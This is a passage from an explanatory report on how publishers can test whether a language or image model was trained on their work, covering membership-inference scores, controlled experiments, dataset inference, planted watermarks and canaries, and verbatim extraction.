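These models strongly memorised a small set of passages, so the effect is probably weaker in a commercial model trained on trillions of tokens. Similar documents still mattered in Banaei and colleagues' more realistic training run. Adding some arXiv papers also made the model better at predicting arXiv papers they had left out. This improvement was nearly twice as large as the extra gain from including a particular paper.

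In Liu and colleagues' news experiment, the AUC was 0.98 for detecting a family of near-duplicates as a whole, but 0.75 for detecting the exact passage once near-duplicates were in the data.

### An exact copy, a work or a source

A publisher has to decide what the consent rule protects before choosing a test. If the rule protects a work, as copyright does, a test for all versions of an article together is suitable, provided that the comparison models were not trained on any of them. The publisher must also show that the shared wording is its own. If two newspapers printed the same agency report, the test may support the agency's claim instead.

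A licence might instead cover one exact version. Suppose the newspaper licenses its corrected archive but excludes the original articles. The two versions of an article may differ by only a sentence, so a high score for the original could come from training on the licensed correction. Liu and colleagues recommend that testers report error rates for all four cases and give no verdict on an exact copy if they can't rule out near-duplicates. The newspaper would then need to inspect the training data or obtain a signed record of its contents.

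A robots.txt opt-out applies to a source, but no score based on an article's text can distinguish the newspaper's copy from an identical one on a partner site. To show which copy the developer used, the newspaper would need a server log, the source address in the developer's dataset, or a different random mark in each site's copy. Courts may interpret an EU opt-out on the newspaper's site as protecting the article wherever it appears, in which case a test that detects the use of any copy could show that the developer used the protected text. If the opt-out protects only the copy on that site, the same result would not show whether the developer used that copy.

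## Controlled experiments on membership inference

Outsiders can't measure a test's error rate on a closed commercial model, but researchers can do so on a small open one by randomly choosing which documents to add to its training data. Banaei and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology published an unusually well-controlled experiment of this kind in October 2026. Training on a document just once left a measurable trace, but with a single threshold for all documents, even a near-ideal test missed over 90% of the documents used in training. Whole collections were much easier to detect. Thirteen pairs of similar documents, with one document from each pair used in training, were usually enough.

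### How a test scores a document

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To score an article, a tester feeds it to the model and records the probability the model assigned to each token in the article. The tester then takes the natural logarithm of each probability. This log-probability is zero when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls.

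If ℓ<sub>t</sub> is the log-probability of token *t* and the article has *T* tokens, the three main scores are:

- average log-probability = (1/*T*) × Σ ℓ<sub>t</sub>
- Min-K% = the average of the lowest K% of the ℓ<sub>t</sub>
- reference ratio = (1/*T*) × Σ (ℓ<sub>t</sub> − ℓ<sub>t</sub><sup>ref</sup>), where "ref" marks the log-probability from a reference model

Researchers often reverse the sign of the first score and call it the loss. Min-K% ignores the easy words, which almost any model can predict, and checks whether the article contains words to which the model assigned a very low probability. The reference ratio measures how much better the suspect model predicts the article than a similar model that wasn't trained on it does.

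For example, suppose an article contains the sentence "The fire gutted the cannery", and each word is one token:

| Token | Suspect model | Log | Reference model | Log | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 |
| fire | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0 |
| gutted | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.08 | −2.53 | 0.22 |
| the | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0 |
| cannery | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.69 |
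| **Average** | | **−1.45** | | **−1.63** | **0.18** |

The average log-probability is −1.45. With K set to 40, Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the two least likely words, "gutted" and "cannery", and gives −3.11. The reference ratio is 0.18.

The first two scores depend heavily on how predictable the sentence is. A routine weather report could score above −1.45 even if the developer never trained on it. The reference ratio removes much of this effect, because both models give a routine sentence high probability. But the ratio in this example is unrealistically large. In the KTH experiment, training on a document once raised its average log-probability by only 0.022, or about 2% more probability per token on average.

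### Near-chance results in 2024 and 2025

Early tests on large language models did little better than guessing. Duan, Suri and colleagues tried five scores on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public text collection whose makers had set some documents aside, so the researchers could compare used and unused documents from the same sources.

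For the largest model and the Pile as a whole, the AUC was 0.513 for the loss and 0.558 for a comparison with a reference model. No score exceeded 0.6 on any source except the code-sharing site GitHub. Duan and colleagues attributed the low scores partly to the fact that developers usually train these models on a huge dataset for only about one pass. The used and unused texts also shared a lot of wording. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the unused Wikipedia pages also appeared in the training data.

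These tests used at most one reference model, so their poor results could have been due to weak methods. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried a test that needed much more computation. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of web pages, so that some models had trained on any given page and others hadn't. The test compared the suspect model's loss on a page with the losses of both groups, using 128 reference models at a time.

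Under typical training conditions, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model's AUC was 0.553. The test worked better when the researchers repeated the data. Ten passes through the same dataset raised one model's AUC to 0.797.

The test's results for single pages were unstable. For many pages, its chance of detecting that the model had trained on them was close to 50%, and changing the random order of the training data could reverse the result. Hayes and colleagues also checked the 1,000 pages with the highest scores for one model. The model had trained on 713 of them, so the other 287 would have been false positives.

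### A coin flip and a twin

Banaei and colleagues used OLMo 2 1B, an Allen Institute for AI (AI2) model with about 1 billion parameters. AI2 publishes the model's training data, the order in which the model trained on it, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), so the researchers could repeat the second stage of training, called mid-training, which covers 50 billion tokens. The first stage, with 4 trillion tokens, would have cost too much to repeat.

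The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers made 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The two documents in a pair came from the same source, had similar lengths and were about equally hard for the model to predict before the experiment.
2. A coin flip decided which document in each pair to insert into the training data. The other one was left out.
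3. They repeated AI2's training run with the same data in the same order, except that the inserted documents replaced about 0.2% of the chunks of text.
4. They compared the new model with AI2's original one, the twin, which had trained on none of the insertions.

The coin flips rule out the differences in date and topic that spoiled earlier benchmarks. The twin is close to the comparison model that someone accusing a commercial developer can't obtain.

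The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the model trained on the inserted document once and, as far as the researchers could tell, had not trained on either document before. The researchers searched all of AI2's training data for passages of 40 or more words that also appeared in their documents, and replaced 156 documents that overlapped.

On average, training left a clear trace. In 85.4% of pairs, the new model's advantage over the twin was larger for the inserted document than for its partner. But this advantage varied so much between documents that its values for used and unused documents overlapped heavily. The difference within pairs averaged 0.022, with a standard deviation of 0.031. Because of this overlap, the detection rate was only 3.8% at a false-positive rate of 1%, despite an AUC of 0.767.

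The result also depended heavily on the reference model:

| Reference model | AUC | Used documents detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None (average log-probability) | 0.519 | 1.4% |
| Published checkpoint from before the second stage | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| Model retrained on AI2's data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| The twin | 0.767 | 3.8% |

An outsider could download the checkpoint for an open model, but at the strict threshold, using it as a reference was no better than using none. The retrained model was almost as good a reference as the twin, but outsiders can't train one for a commercial model.

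These AUCs are higher than most of those in the 2025 experiment. One possible reason is that the twin's training data was about 99.8% the same as the suspect model's, while the reference models in the 2025 experiment had trained on different random halves of the data. The KTH researchers also inserted their documents late in training and always at the start of a chunk, which may have made them easier to detect.

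### Four correct flags and nine false ones

Suppose a developer trained on 100 of our newspaper's 1,000 articles, once each. Even with the twin as reference, the test would correctly flag about four of the 100 used articles and wrongly flag about nine of the 900 unused ones, so fewer than a third of the roughly 13 flags would be correct. With the published checkpoint as reference, the test would produce about one correct flag and nine false ones.

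Two refinements helped. One was to standardise the ratio. Two articles may have the same average ratio, but in one the suspect model may do slightly better on nearly every word, while in the other it does much better on a few words and worse on the rest. The steady advantage is more convincing. If *d* is the average difference between the two models' log-probabilities and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, the new score is:

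standardised ratio = *d* / (*s* / √*T*<sub>eff</sub>)

Here *T*<sub>eff</sub> is the number of tokens, reduced because differences on neighbouring tokens tend to be similar. This raised the detection rate from 3.8% to 8.8%. Most of the detected documents were long arXiv papers.

The other refinement was to set a separate threshold for each kind of document. About 90% of the inserted text came from arXiv, and training on it also raised the scores of unused arXiv papers. The average unused paper gained 0.042 over the twin, while the average StackExchange post that the model had trained on gained only about 0.032. A single threshold high enough to avoid flagging the unused papers therefore missed most of the used posts. With separate thresholds, the test detected 52% of the used StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of the full arXiv papers.

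For 1,000 articles of which the developer used 100, the published rates would give roughly these results:

| Score and threshold | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference ratio, one threshold | 1% | 4 | 9 |
| Standardised ratio, one threshold | 1% | 9 | 9 |
| Reference ratio, threshold for each kind of document | 1% | 17 | 9 |
| Standardised ratio, threshold for each kind of document | 1% | 31 | 9 |
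| Standardised ratio, one strict threshold | 0.1% | 3 | 1 |

With both refinements, about three-quarters of the flags would be correct. This is the best case, because it requires the twin and enough unused documents of each kind to set the thresholds. The experiment didn't include news articles, which may be easier or harder to detect. A newspaper that wanted a short list with few errors might prefer the strict threshold, but that threshold would miss about 97 of the 100 used articles.

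### Repetition, forgetting and post-training

Repetition made individual documents much easier to detect. The researchers inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times and found that the average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test detected 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These rates are approximate because each number of copies had only about 100 pairs, so the thresholds depended on one or two unused papers.

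This is encouraging for a publisher whose stories appear on many sites, unless the developer removes duplicates before training. The test still wouldn't show which site's copy the developer had used.

The model also partly forgot its training documents. Documents inserted near the start of the stage kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end, compared with 82% for those inserted near the end. But early documents had a stronger effect at first, because the model's weights change more at each step early in the stage. These differences nearly cancelled out, so early and late documents were about equally detectable in the finished model. A different training schedule might give a different result.

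Commercial chatbots go through post-training, in which developers train a model with example answers, preferences between answers and reinforcement learning. Banaei and colleagues applied AI2's full post-training recipe to both models. The average effect kept 89% of its size, but the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. The detection rate at 1% false positives stayed low, at 4.7%. The AUC fell most for StackExchange posts, from 0.962 to 0.745. Post-training is therefore unlikely to erase the evidence completely, but an outsider would have more trouble finding it than the researchers, who had a twin model that had gone through identical post-training.

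A developer may also fine-tune a model on a publisher's articles, often making several passes through a small dataset. This is sometimes much easier to detect. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 on news text and compared it with the original. Their test detected 82.6% of the passages used, at a false-positive rate of 1%. When they used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights, the test detected 1.5%.

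### Testing a whole collection

A newspaper may not need to identify particular articles if it can show that the developer used its archive. Pooling results from many documents makes this easier to show because variations between individual documents tend to average out, while the effect of training remains.

In the KTH experiment, a collection-level test takes the difference in gain between the two documents in each pair and checks whether the average is above zero. The approximate number of pairs it needs is:

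*n* = ((*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>) / *D*)²

*D* is the average difference divided by its standard deviation, or about 0.71 with the twin as reference. The other two terms, which set the error rates, are 1.645 for a 5% risk of a false accusation and 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting real use. The formula then gives just over 12, so the test needs 13 pairs. It needs 14 with the retrained model as reference and 87 with the published checkpoint. Standardising the ratio reduced the number of pairs needed with the twin from 13 to seven.

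A 5% risk is high for a serious accusation, since the test would wrongly flag one in 20 developers who hadn't used the collection. By the same formula, reducing the risk to 0.1% takes about 2.5 times as many pairs, or about 31 with the twin and 217 with the published checkpoint. Either number is still a small part of a newspaper's archive.

The harder requirement is a comparable unused document for each suspect one. When the researchers compared 13 unused arXiv papers with unused StackExchange posts, the test wrongly indicated in over 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers. Adding more documents doesn't correct this error, because the difference between the two groups doesn't average out.

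Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, designed a collection-level test that doesn't need a closely matched reference model. An author supplies published texts that the developer may have used and similar private texts that it can't have used, such as rejected drafts. A trusted third party with access to the model's loss then runs the test:

1. It splits both sets of texts in half.
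2. It calculates 52 scores for each text in the first halves and learns which combination best separates the suspect texts from the private ones.
3. It applies this combination to the second halves and tests whether the average scores differ.

Because different scores work for different kinds of text, the method learns new weights for them on each collection. Maini and colleagues tested it on Pythia and the 20 parts of the Pile. With 1,000 texts, it detected the training data in all 20 parts, and about 100 texts were enough for more than half of them. It produced no false positives when they compared unused texts with other unused texts, but 20 trials without an error are compatible with a true error rate as high as 14%.

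The method later failed in a case that seemed easy. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* shuffled one blogger's posts and divided them into three groups. It fine-tuned a model on the first group, then used the second as the suspect texts and the third for comparison. In all five versions of the experiment, the test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the second group. Each post had its own subject and vocabulary, and the test counted these differences as evidence of training. An author could exploit this weakness by supplying unsuitable comparison texts.

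### Finding suspicious articles in a collection

Even if a test shows that a developer used part of an archive, the publisher may still need to list the particular works used. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026), published in November, proposes a method that limits the share of works wrongly included in such a list.

Their method scores each document in chunks and gives extra weight to chunks with strong evidence, because training may leave a clear trace in only a few passages. It then compares the document's score with those of *n* unused documents and calculates a p-value:

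*p* = (1 + number of unused documents that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

If the developer hadn't used the document, a p-value of 1% or less would occur at most 1% of the time. To make the list, the method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With *m* documents and a tolerated share *q* of false listings, it finds the last rank *r* at which the p-value is at most *r* × *q* / *m*, and lists every document up to that rank.

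Suppose our newspaper tests ten articles and tolerates a false share of 10%. The limits are 1% for the smallest p-value, 2% for the second smallest, 3% for the third, and so on. If the p-values are 0.4%, 1.5%, 2.8%, 9% and six values above 20%, the newspaper would list the three articles with the lowest p-values. To get a p-value as low as 0.4%, it would need at least 249 comparable unused articles. The 10% limit applies to the average over many audits, so a single list could contain a larger share of errors.

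On arXiv papers from the Pile and a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the lists included fewer than 10% of the papers used in training, and the average share of wrongly listed papers stayed below 10%. When the model had trained on half of a collection, a separate test of the whole collection detected the training in about 75% of collections of 30 papers and in all collections of 100. For another model, which had trained twice on medical questions and answers during fine-tuning, the lists included about 75% of the used records.

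The comparison documents mattered here too. When Niu and colleagues used medical records with longer answers for comparison, the false share exceeded 10% in some collections. To learn how to combine the scores, they also needed some documents they knew the model had used. A publisher might have to get the developer to identify such documents.

### Who has comparable unused documents

Publishers have some texts that weren't used in training, such as drafts and newer articles, but these are often a poor match for the articles in dispute. A newspaper could prepare for future disputes by randomly choosing some finished articles to keep off the web, but it would lose readers. This method also couldn't help with articles the newspaper has already published, and it would work only if the withheld articles never leaked.

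A developer is in a better position because it can search its training data and may have set aside similar documents to evaluate the model. It also has checkpoints, including some from before the model trained on a disputed collection. A court or regulator could ask for the set-aside documents and the model's scores on them. But a developer that can prove which articles it left out can usually also say which ones it used. If the developer cooperates, searching the data would therefore be simpler, and a statistical test would be more useful as a check on the developer's answer.

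Generated material might reduce the need for real unused documents. In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make altered versions of suspect pictures, which served as the unused set. They passed the originals through part of the same software so that the generator's visual traces wouldn't distinguish the two sets. They then estimated what share of a collection a model had trained on. For most of the five image models they tested, the average error was below ten percentage points. They didn't test text models, and earlier attempts to generate unused text have had mixed results.

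### Larger models and hidden probabilities

The KTH results come from one small model and the second stage of its training. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) examined larger versions of OLMo 2, with up to 32 billion parameters. It ran 18 tests on texts used in training and unused texts with similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar quality and dates. The best average AUC was 0.68. One of the tests that reached it simply adjusts the model's score for how well ordinary compression software can shrink the text. Overall, test performance rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters, then levelled off at 32 billion.

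These AUCs are higher than the 0.52 to 0.57 that Banaei and colleagues found without a reference model. This may be partly because Shi and colleagues didn't match the texts on how hard they were to predict and included sets of maths problems, which were especially easy to detect. Neither study shows how well the tests would work on the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

A developer that rewrites its training data can also weaken the evidence, as *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* found.

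All the scores for text described here use the probability that a model gives to each token of the publisher's text. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for a model they can download, but a commercial service may return only the text its model writes. For such services, *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes comparing the text a model writes before and after fine-tuning. This method works only where the service lets customers fine-tune the model, and it still needs a set of documents that the developer didn't use.

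## Marks planted in data before publication

Most publishers have no unused articles that closely match the ones they want to test, but they can create a comparison before they publish by planting a mark. A planted mark, also called a canary or data watermark, is a secret random signal that a publisher adds to its data so it can later detect whether a model was trained on that data. The publisher picks one mark at random from many, publishes it and keeps the others secret. If a model later predicts the published mark much better than the others, its developer probably trained on the data. Because the mark was picked at random, the publisher can calculate the test's false-positive rate, which outsiders can't do for an ordinary membership test on a commercial model. The main difficulty is getting a model to learn the mark, which can take dozens or even thousands of copies.

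### The rank test

The code number our newspaper hid in a web page illustrated the rank test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news provider could add a random nine-digit number, such as 456-844-200, to each article it posts. Suppose our newspaper puts one such number in several hundred articles. The billion possible numbers are too many to test, so the newspaper also draws 999 numbers that it never publishes.

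If a suspect model's loss is 1.9 for the published number and at least 2.2 for all the others, the published number ranks first. A model that wasn't trained on the articles would produce this result by chance once in 1,000 times. A rank of 40th would be weak evidence, because such a model would have a 4% chance of producing a rank at least that good.

The newspaper must still account for how many models it tests. If it tests 20 models that never used its articles, its number has about a 2% chance of ranking first in at least one of them. A developer could also object that the newspaper chose the 999 other numbers after seeing how the model scored them. The newspaper could rule this out by depositing the full list with a notary before publication and recording which number it drew.

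With 1,000 candidates, the rank test can't show a probability below 1 in 1,000, however well the model knows the mark. Researchers therefore often report a Z-score:

*Z* = (*L* − *μ*) / *σ*

*L* is the loss on the published mark, and *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation of the losses on the unpublished marks. If the published number has a loss of 1.9, and the other 999 have an average loss of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the published number's Z-score is −6. A score of −2 roughly corresponds to the conventional 5% significance threshold.

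### Random strings and lookalike letters

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, tested two kinds of mark. The first was a string of random characters added to the end of every document in a collection. In small models trained on 100 million tokens, marking more documents made the string easier to detect, but marking more than about 200 helped little. Longer strings worked better because a model's average loss varies less from one long random string to another, so the published one stands out more.

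The second mark replaces some letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "a" for a Latin one. The text looks the same to a reader, but the model receives different tokens. The stronger version randomly selects which letters to replace in each word, then spells that word the same way throughout the collection. This version was about as easy to detect as a 20-character random string. However, if several publishers used lookalikes, each publisher's mark would become harder to detect because the model would learn so many odd spellings. This problem barely affected random strings.

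A larger training dataset dilutes a mark. When Wei and colleagues kept the number of marked documents at 256 and increased the dataset to as much as 12 billion tokens, the mark weakened in a model with 70 million parameters but hardly changed in one with 410 million. *Hubble* (2025) confirms the dilution effect in its core experiment, which used larger models trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

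In the largest test, Wei and colleagues looked for hashes from StackExchange that had not been planted as marks. Hashes are random-looking strings of letters and digits computed from a file or message, and programmers often post them. The test used BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters trained on about 366 billion tokens. It reliably detected hashes that occurred more than 90 times in the training data, with a false-positive rate below 5%. One 128-character hash that occurred only 12 times was also detectable, with a Z-score below −10. Two others that occurred many times were hard to detect because most of the copies were in a single document. A publisher would therefore do better to spread a mark over many pages.

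### Trap sentences in books

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps to catch copiers. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, applied the idea to books. They used a language model to write a different trap passage for each of 6,000 public-domain books, then inserted it between one and 1,000 times. In another 1,500 books, they repeated a passage from the book itself 100 times. A partner team trained CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on 3 trillion tokens that included these books. The researchers then used a reference model to compare the traps with similar passages they had left out. The table shows the results for the traps that the language model wrote.

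| Length of trap | AUC, 10 copies | AUC, 100 copies | AUC, 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Even the best result is far from proof that a single book was used. An AUC of 0.748 means that a used trap ranks above about three-quarters of the unused ones on average, so its average rank among 1,000 candidates would be around 250. Less predictable text was easier to detect. For the longest, most repeated traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable passages to 0.8 for the least predictable.

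These results are much weaker than those for BLOOM. CroissantLLM has less than a hundredth as many parameters and trained on about eight times as much text, which probably explains much of the difference.

### One of several wordings

A publisher can avoid repeating a mark by hiding a faint signal in the wording of many documents. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, propose a method with three steps:

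1. A language model rewrites each document several times. For each version, a different secret key makes the model slightly favour a different random set of words.
2. The owner publishes one version of each document and keeps the others private.
3. The owner measures how well a suspect model predicts each published version compared with the average of its private versions. A statistical test, the paired t-test, then pools the differences.

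The researchers continued training Pythia 1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, on marked text mixed with ordinary web pages. Each marked document appeared only once. The p-values for four sets of test questions ranged from 0.0007 to 0.000007. For 44 newsletter posts, which the test compared paragraph by paragraph, the p-value was 0.0024. It was far lower for 500 scientific abstracts.

Those p-values may be too low. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang's *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) applied STAMP to models that had never seen the marked text and found that its false-positive rate could exceed the stated level. One possible reason is that the t-test counts each document as separate evidence. If a model already gives high probability to the words the public key favours, it may prefer the published version of every document without having trained on any of them.

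A separate random choice for each document avoids this problem. *RepoMark* (2025) does this for computer code. The code's owner publishes one of several equivalent versions of each piece of code. The test then uses the model to rank each published version among its alternatives, and adds up the ranks. The newspaper could similarly write two versions of each of 100 articles and flip a coin to decide which version of each to publish. A model that hadn't trained on the articles would rank the published version first about 50 times, and would do so 65 or more times in only about 0.2% of such tests.

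Other websites may quote the published wording, and a developer may train on those quotations instead of the newspaper's page. Rastogi and colleagues argue that publication affects all versions equally because they have the same meaning, but a word-for-word quotation repeats only the published one. A positive result would still show that the model learned the newspaper's wording, but not which site it came from.

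### Marks that show up in a model's answers

All these tests need the probability the model gives each token, which commercial services often don't provide. Huang and colleagues designed a mark that can be detected from the model's output text alone. They drew 250 secret pairs of words, such as "primarily" and "occurs", and had GPT-5 lightly edit 1,000 test questions so that the words in each pair appeared together more often. They then fine-tuned a model on the edited questions, had it write 20,000 new ones, and checked whether the secret pairs appeared together unusually often compared with other pairs from the same vocabulary.

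Like the rank test, this test has a known limit on false positives, because the researchers drew the pairs at random. With that limit set at 5%, it detected the mark in 58 of 60 fine-tuning runs on models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Two earlier methods that also used only the answers succeeded in 36 and 10 runs.

The mark remained detectable when the questions made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning text. A newspaper's share of a large training dataset is far smaller. For example, a million articles of 1,000 tokens each would be 0.01% of a dataset of 10 trillion tokens. The method is therefore currently more promising for detecting when someone fine-tunes a model on the newspaper's archive.

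Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, planted invented facts, such as that a dish called Heritage Pie comes from Argentina. A tester can ask a chatbot where the dish comes from. In a model with 160 million parameters, once 256 documents described the pie, the mark was statistically significant at every length they tried. A newspaper could hardly print that many stories about an invented dish, and if readers repeated the claim elsewhere, a model could learn it without training on the newspaper.

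### Random strings already in the text

Planted marks can't help with articles that a developer has already copied. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution, using random strings already in the data, such as hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. Since the rules for producing such strings are public, a tester can generate as many alternatives as needed. An old hash can then serve as the published mark, and newly generated hashes as the unpublished ones.

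The researchers took 100 such strings from each collection and generated 127 alternatives for each string. They combined several membership scores to rank each real string among its alternatives, then checked whether the real strings ranked unusually well overall. They tested three Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and OLMo 7B. All 31 tests on collections used in training gave p-values of 0.0031 or less. The seven tests on unused collections gave p-values between 0.066 and 0.96, so none was a false positive at the researchers' 1% threshold.

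Seven tests alone are too few to establish a low error rate. The main reason to trust the method is that the real and generated strings come from the same random process. Small mistakes in reproducing that process can make the test unreliable. When the researchers generated strings in a slightly wrong format, such as with different capitalization, the test produced false positives.

The strings must also be specific to the owner's site. For example, the hash of an empty file appears in error messages all over the web, so a model that has memorized it could have learned it from another site. A programming forum may have thousands of suitable strings, but most news stories and novels have none.

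Rossi and colleagues also tried the method on school maths problems, replacing the numbers with new ones that still worked. With 100 problems, they detected fine-tuning with a p-value of about 0.000002. But people who write such problems tend to choose convenient numbers, so a model might prefer the originals even without training on them. A newspaper would have the same difficulty with the figures in its stories, because those figures aren't random.

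### What a mark does to the text

Lookalike letters are invisible to readers but can interfere with search engines and other software. Rastogi and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B answered 69% of the original questions in a general-knowledge test correctly, compared with 44% when the questions contained lookalike letters and 66% when they were reworded with STAMP. A newspaper that used lookalike letters to mark an archive it licenses to AI companies would be selling them damaged text.

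Rewording also adds work, because someone has to check that the text is still right. When Rastogi and colleagues showed researchers reworded abstracts of their own papers, the researchers accepted or preferred 28 of 40, wanted minor edits to 11 and major edits to one. At that rate, a newspaper that published a thousand articles a week might need an editor to correct hundreds of them.

A publisher can hide a random string or a trap in a web page's code, where readers won't see it. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that the crawling software used by Common Crawl picked up a trap from an invisible part of a page. A dataset builder could still remove the trap later by keeping only the article. Developers also remove repeated text to improve their data, which can delete marks by accident. In an experiment by Cui, Wei and colleagues, a standard filter removed about half the copies of a repeated 100-token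 passage. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes traps whose copies differ slightly, making them more likely to survive this step, but acknowledges that other quality filters might affect them.

A developer that wanted to hide its use of the data could also look for marks and remove them. So if a publisher doesn't find its mark in a model, that is weak evidence that the developer didn't use the publisher's articles.

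### Marks in images

Researchers began marking images before text. According to the survey *SoK* (2024), Sablayrolles and colleagues added the same random pattern to all training images of one class, such as dogs, and looked for the pattern's effect on an image classifier. With image generators, the owner usually has to find the mark in the pictures the model produces. This was difficult at first. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025) found that leading watermarks for one major family of image generators didn't survive when someone trained a new model on the marked images.

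Newer marks survive much better, at least in fine-tuning. *HMARK* (2025) reports 98.57% detection accuracy on images from a model fine-tuned on marked pictures. *BitMark* (2025) detected 99.7% of such images at a 1% false-positive rate when the fine-tuned model had the same design as the model that generated the marked pictures. But BitMark adds its mark while a model generates an image, so it can't protect an existing photograph.

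Ho, Satheesh and colleagues (2026), in *SpectralCanary*, published a method in October that works on existing pictures. It separates each picture into broad patterns of light and colour and finer details, then blends in a little of the broad pattern of a secret image:

marked = original + *α* × *M* × (secret − original)

The blending strength *α* is 0.02, and *M* falls from 1 for the broadest pattern towards zero for fine details. The marked picture therefore takes at most 2% of any pattern from the secret image, and the change is hard to see. Marking a picture took 0.39 seconds on an ordinary processor.

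The researchers fine-tuned two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on marked Pokémon pictures, in some cases after changing the captions or having another model redraw the pictures. On average, they detected 91.1% of the generated images at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 73.2% for the next-best method. When they pooled 30 images from each model, they correctly judged whether that model had trained on marked pictures at least 99.6% of the time in seven of eight settings. In the eighth, where the newer version of Stable Diffusion trained on randomly altered copies, they were right only 58.5% of the time.

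Unlike the rank test, SpectralCanary relies on comparison models trained on unmarked pictures to estimate its false-positive rate. An outsider would have to find or train suitable models, so the problem of the missing comparison returns. The owner could instead draw the secret image at random from many candidates and check whether it stands out from the rest, but the main experiments used one fixed image. Estimates of false positives can be wrong, as *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) found for an earlier image-marking method that greatly underestimated them.

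### A newspaper, a novelist and a photographer

A newspaper with a million pages is in the best position to use marks. For BLOOM, 90 copies of a mark were enough. If the number needed grows in proportion to the training data, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 2,500. This is a rough estimate, because larger models tend to learn marks more easily and data cleaning may remove some copies. The newspaper could put a different random string in each group of 2,500 pages, which would make 400 separate marks. It could also use a different set of marks in the articles it sends to partner sites, to help show which copy a developer used.

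A mark can also help date a copy. Suppose the newspaper had changed its marks in August 2023, on the day it blocked AI crawlers. If tests detected a new mark in a later model, somebody must have copied the page after the block. A licensee or a search engine might have made the copy rather than the developer, but the newspaper could at least rule out an older copy as the source.

The newspaper would still need the model's token probabilities. A court or regulator could order the developer to calculate the losses for all 1,000 candidates without telling it which one the newspaper had published.

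A novelist with one book has far fewer options. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap come to about 100,000 tokens, slightly more than the average book in Meeus and colleagues' experiment. Adding them would roughly double the book's length, and a small model still might not learn the trap well enough for a convincing test. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that traps may not be practical for book authors.

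Rewording is more promising in principle. The 44 newsletter posts that STAMP detected contained about 95,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Few novelists would let a language model rewrite every paragraph, but an author could write two versions of several hundred sentences and flip a coin to decide which version of each to publish. Every copy of the book, including pirated ones, would then carry the mark. None of these experiments tested that on a novel. The newsletter posts also made up a much larger share of their dataset, which had only about 3.3 billion tokens, than a book would of a commercial model's training data.

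A mark blended into the photographer's pictures stays with copies on other sites, even when software strips the metadata, so SpectralCanary could help if someone fine-tunes an image generator on the portfolio to imitate its style. There is much less reason to expect it to work for a general image model, because a portfolio of 10,000 photos would be less than 0.0002% of a dataset the size of LAION's. Ho and colleagues also didn't test what happens when marked pictures are mixed into a larger unmarked collection.

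## What a model's outputs reveal about its sources

A publisher that never marked its articles and can't get token probabilities from a commercial model can still read what the model writes. If the model reproduces a long passage word for word, its developer almost certainly trained it on some copy of that passage. Researchers have extracted nearly all of four books from one commercial model, but they got far less from most of the books they tried. Other tools trace an answer to particular training documents, but only someone with the training data can use them.

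### How long a match has to be

A standard extraction test takes a 100-token passage, gives the model the first 50 tokens and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50 (about 37 words). The length matters because the probabilities of the tokens multiply. A model that gave every correct token a 90% probability would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time (0.9<sup>50</sup>). Models rarely predict ordinary prose even that well unless they have memorised it.

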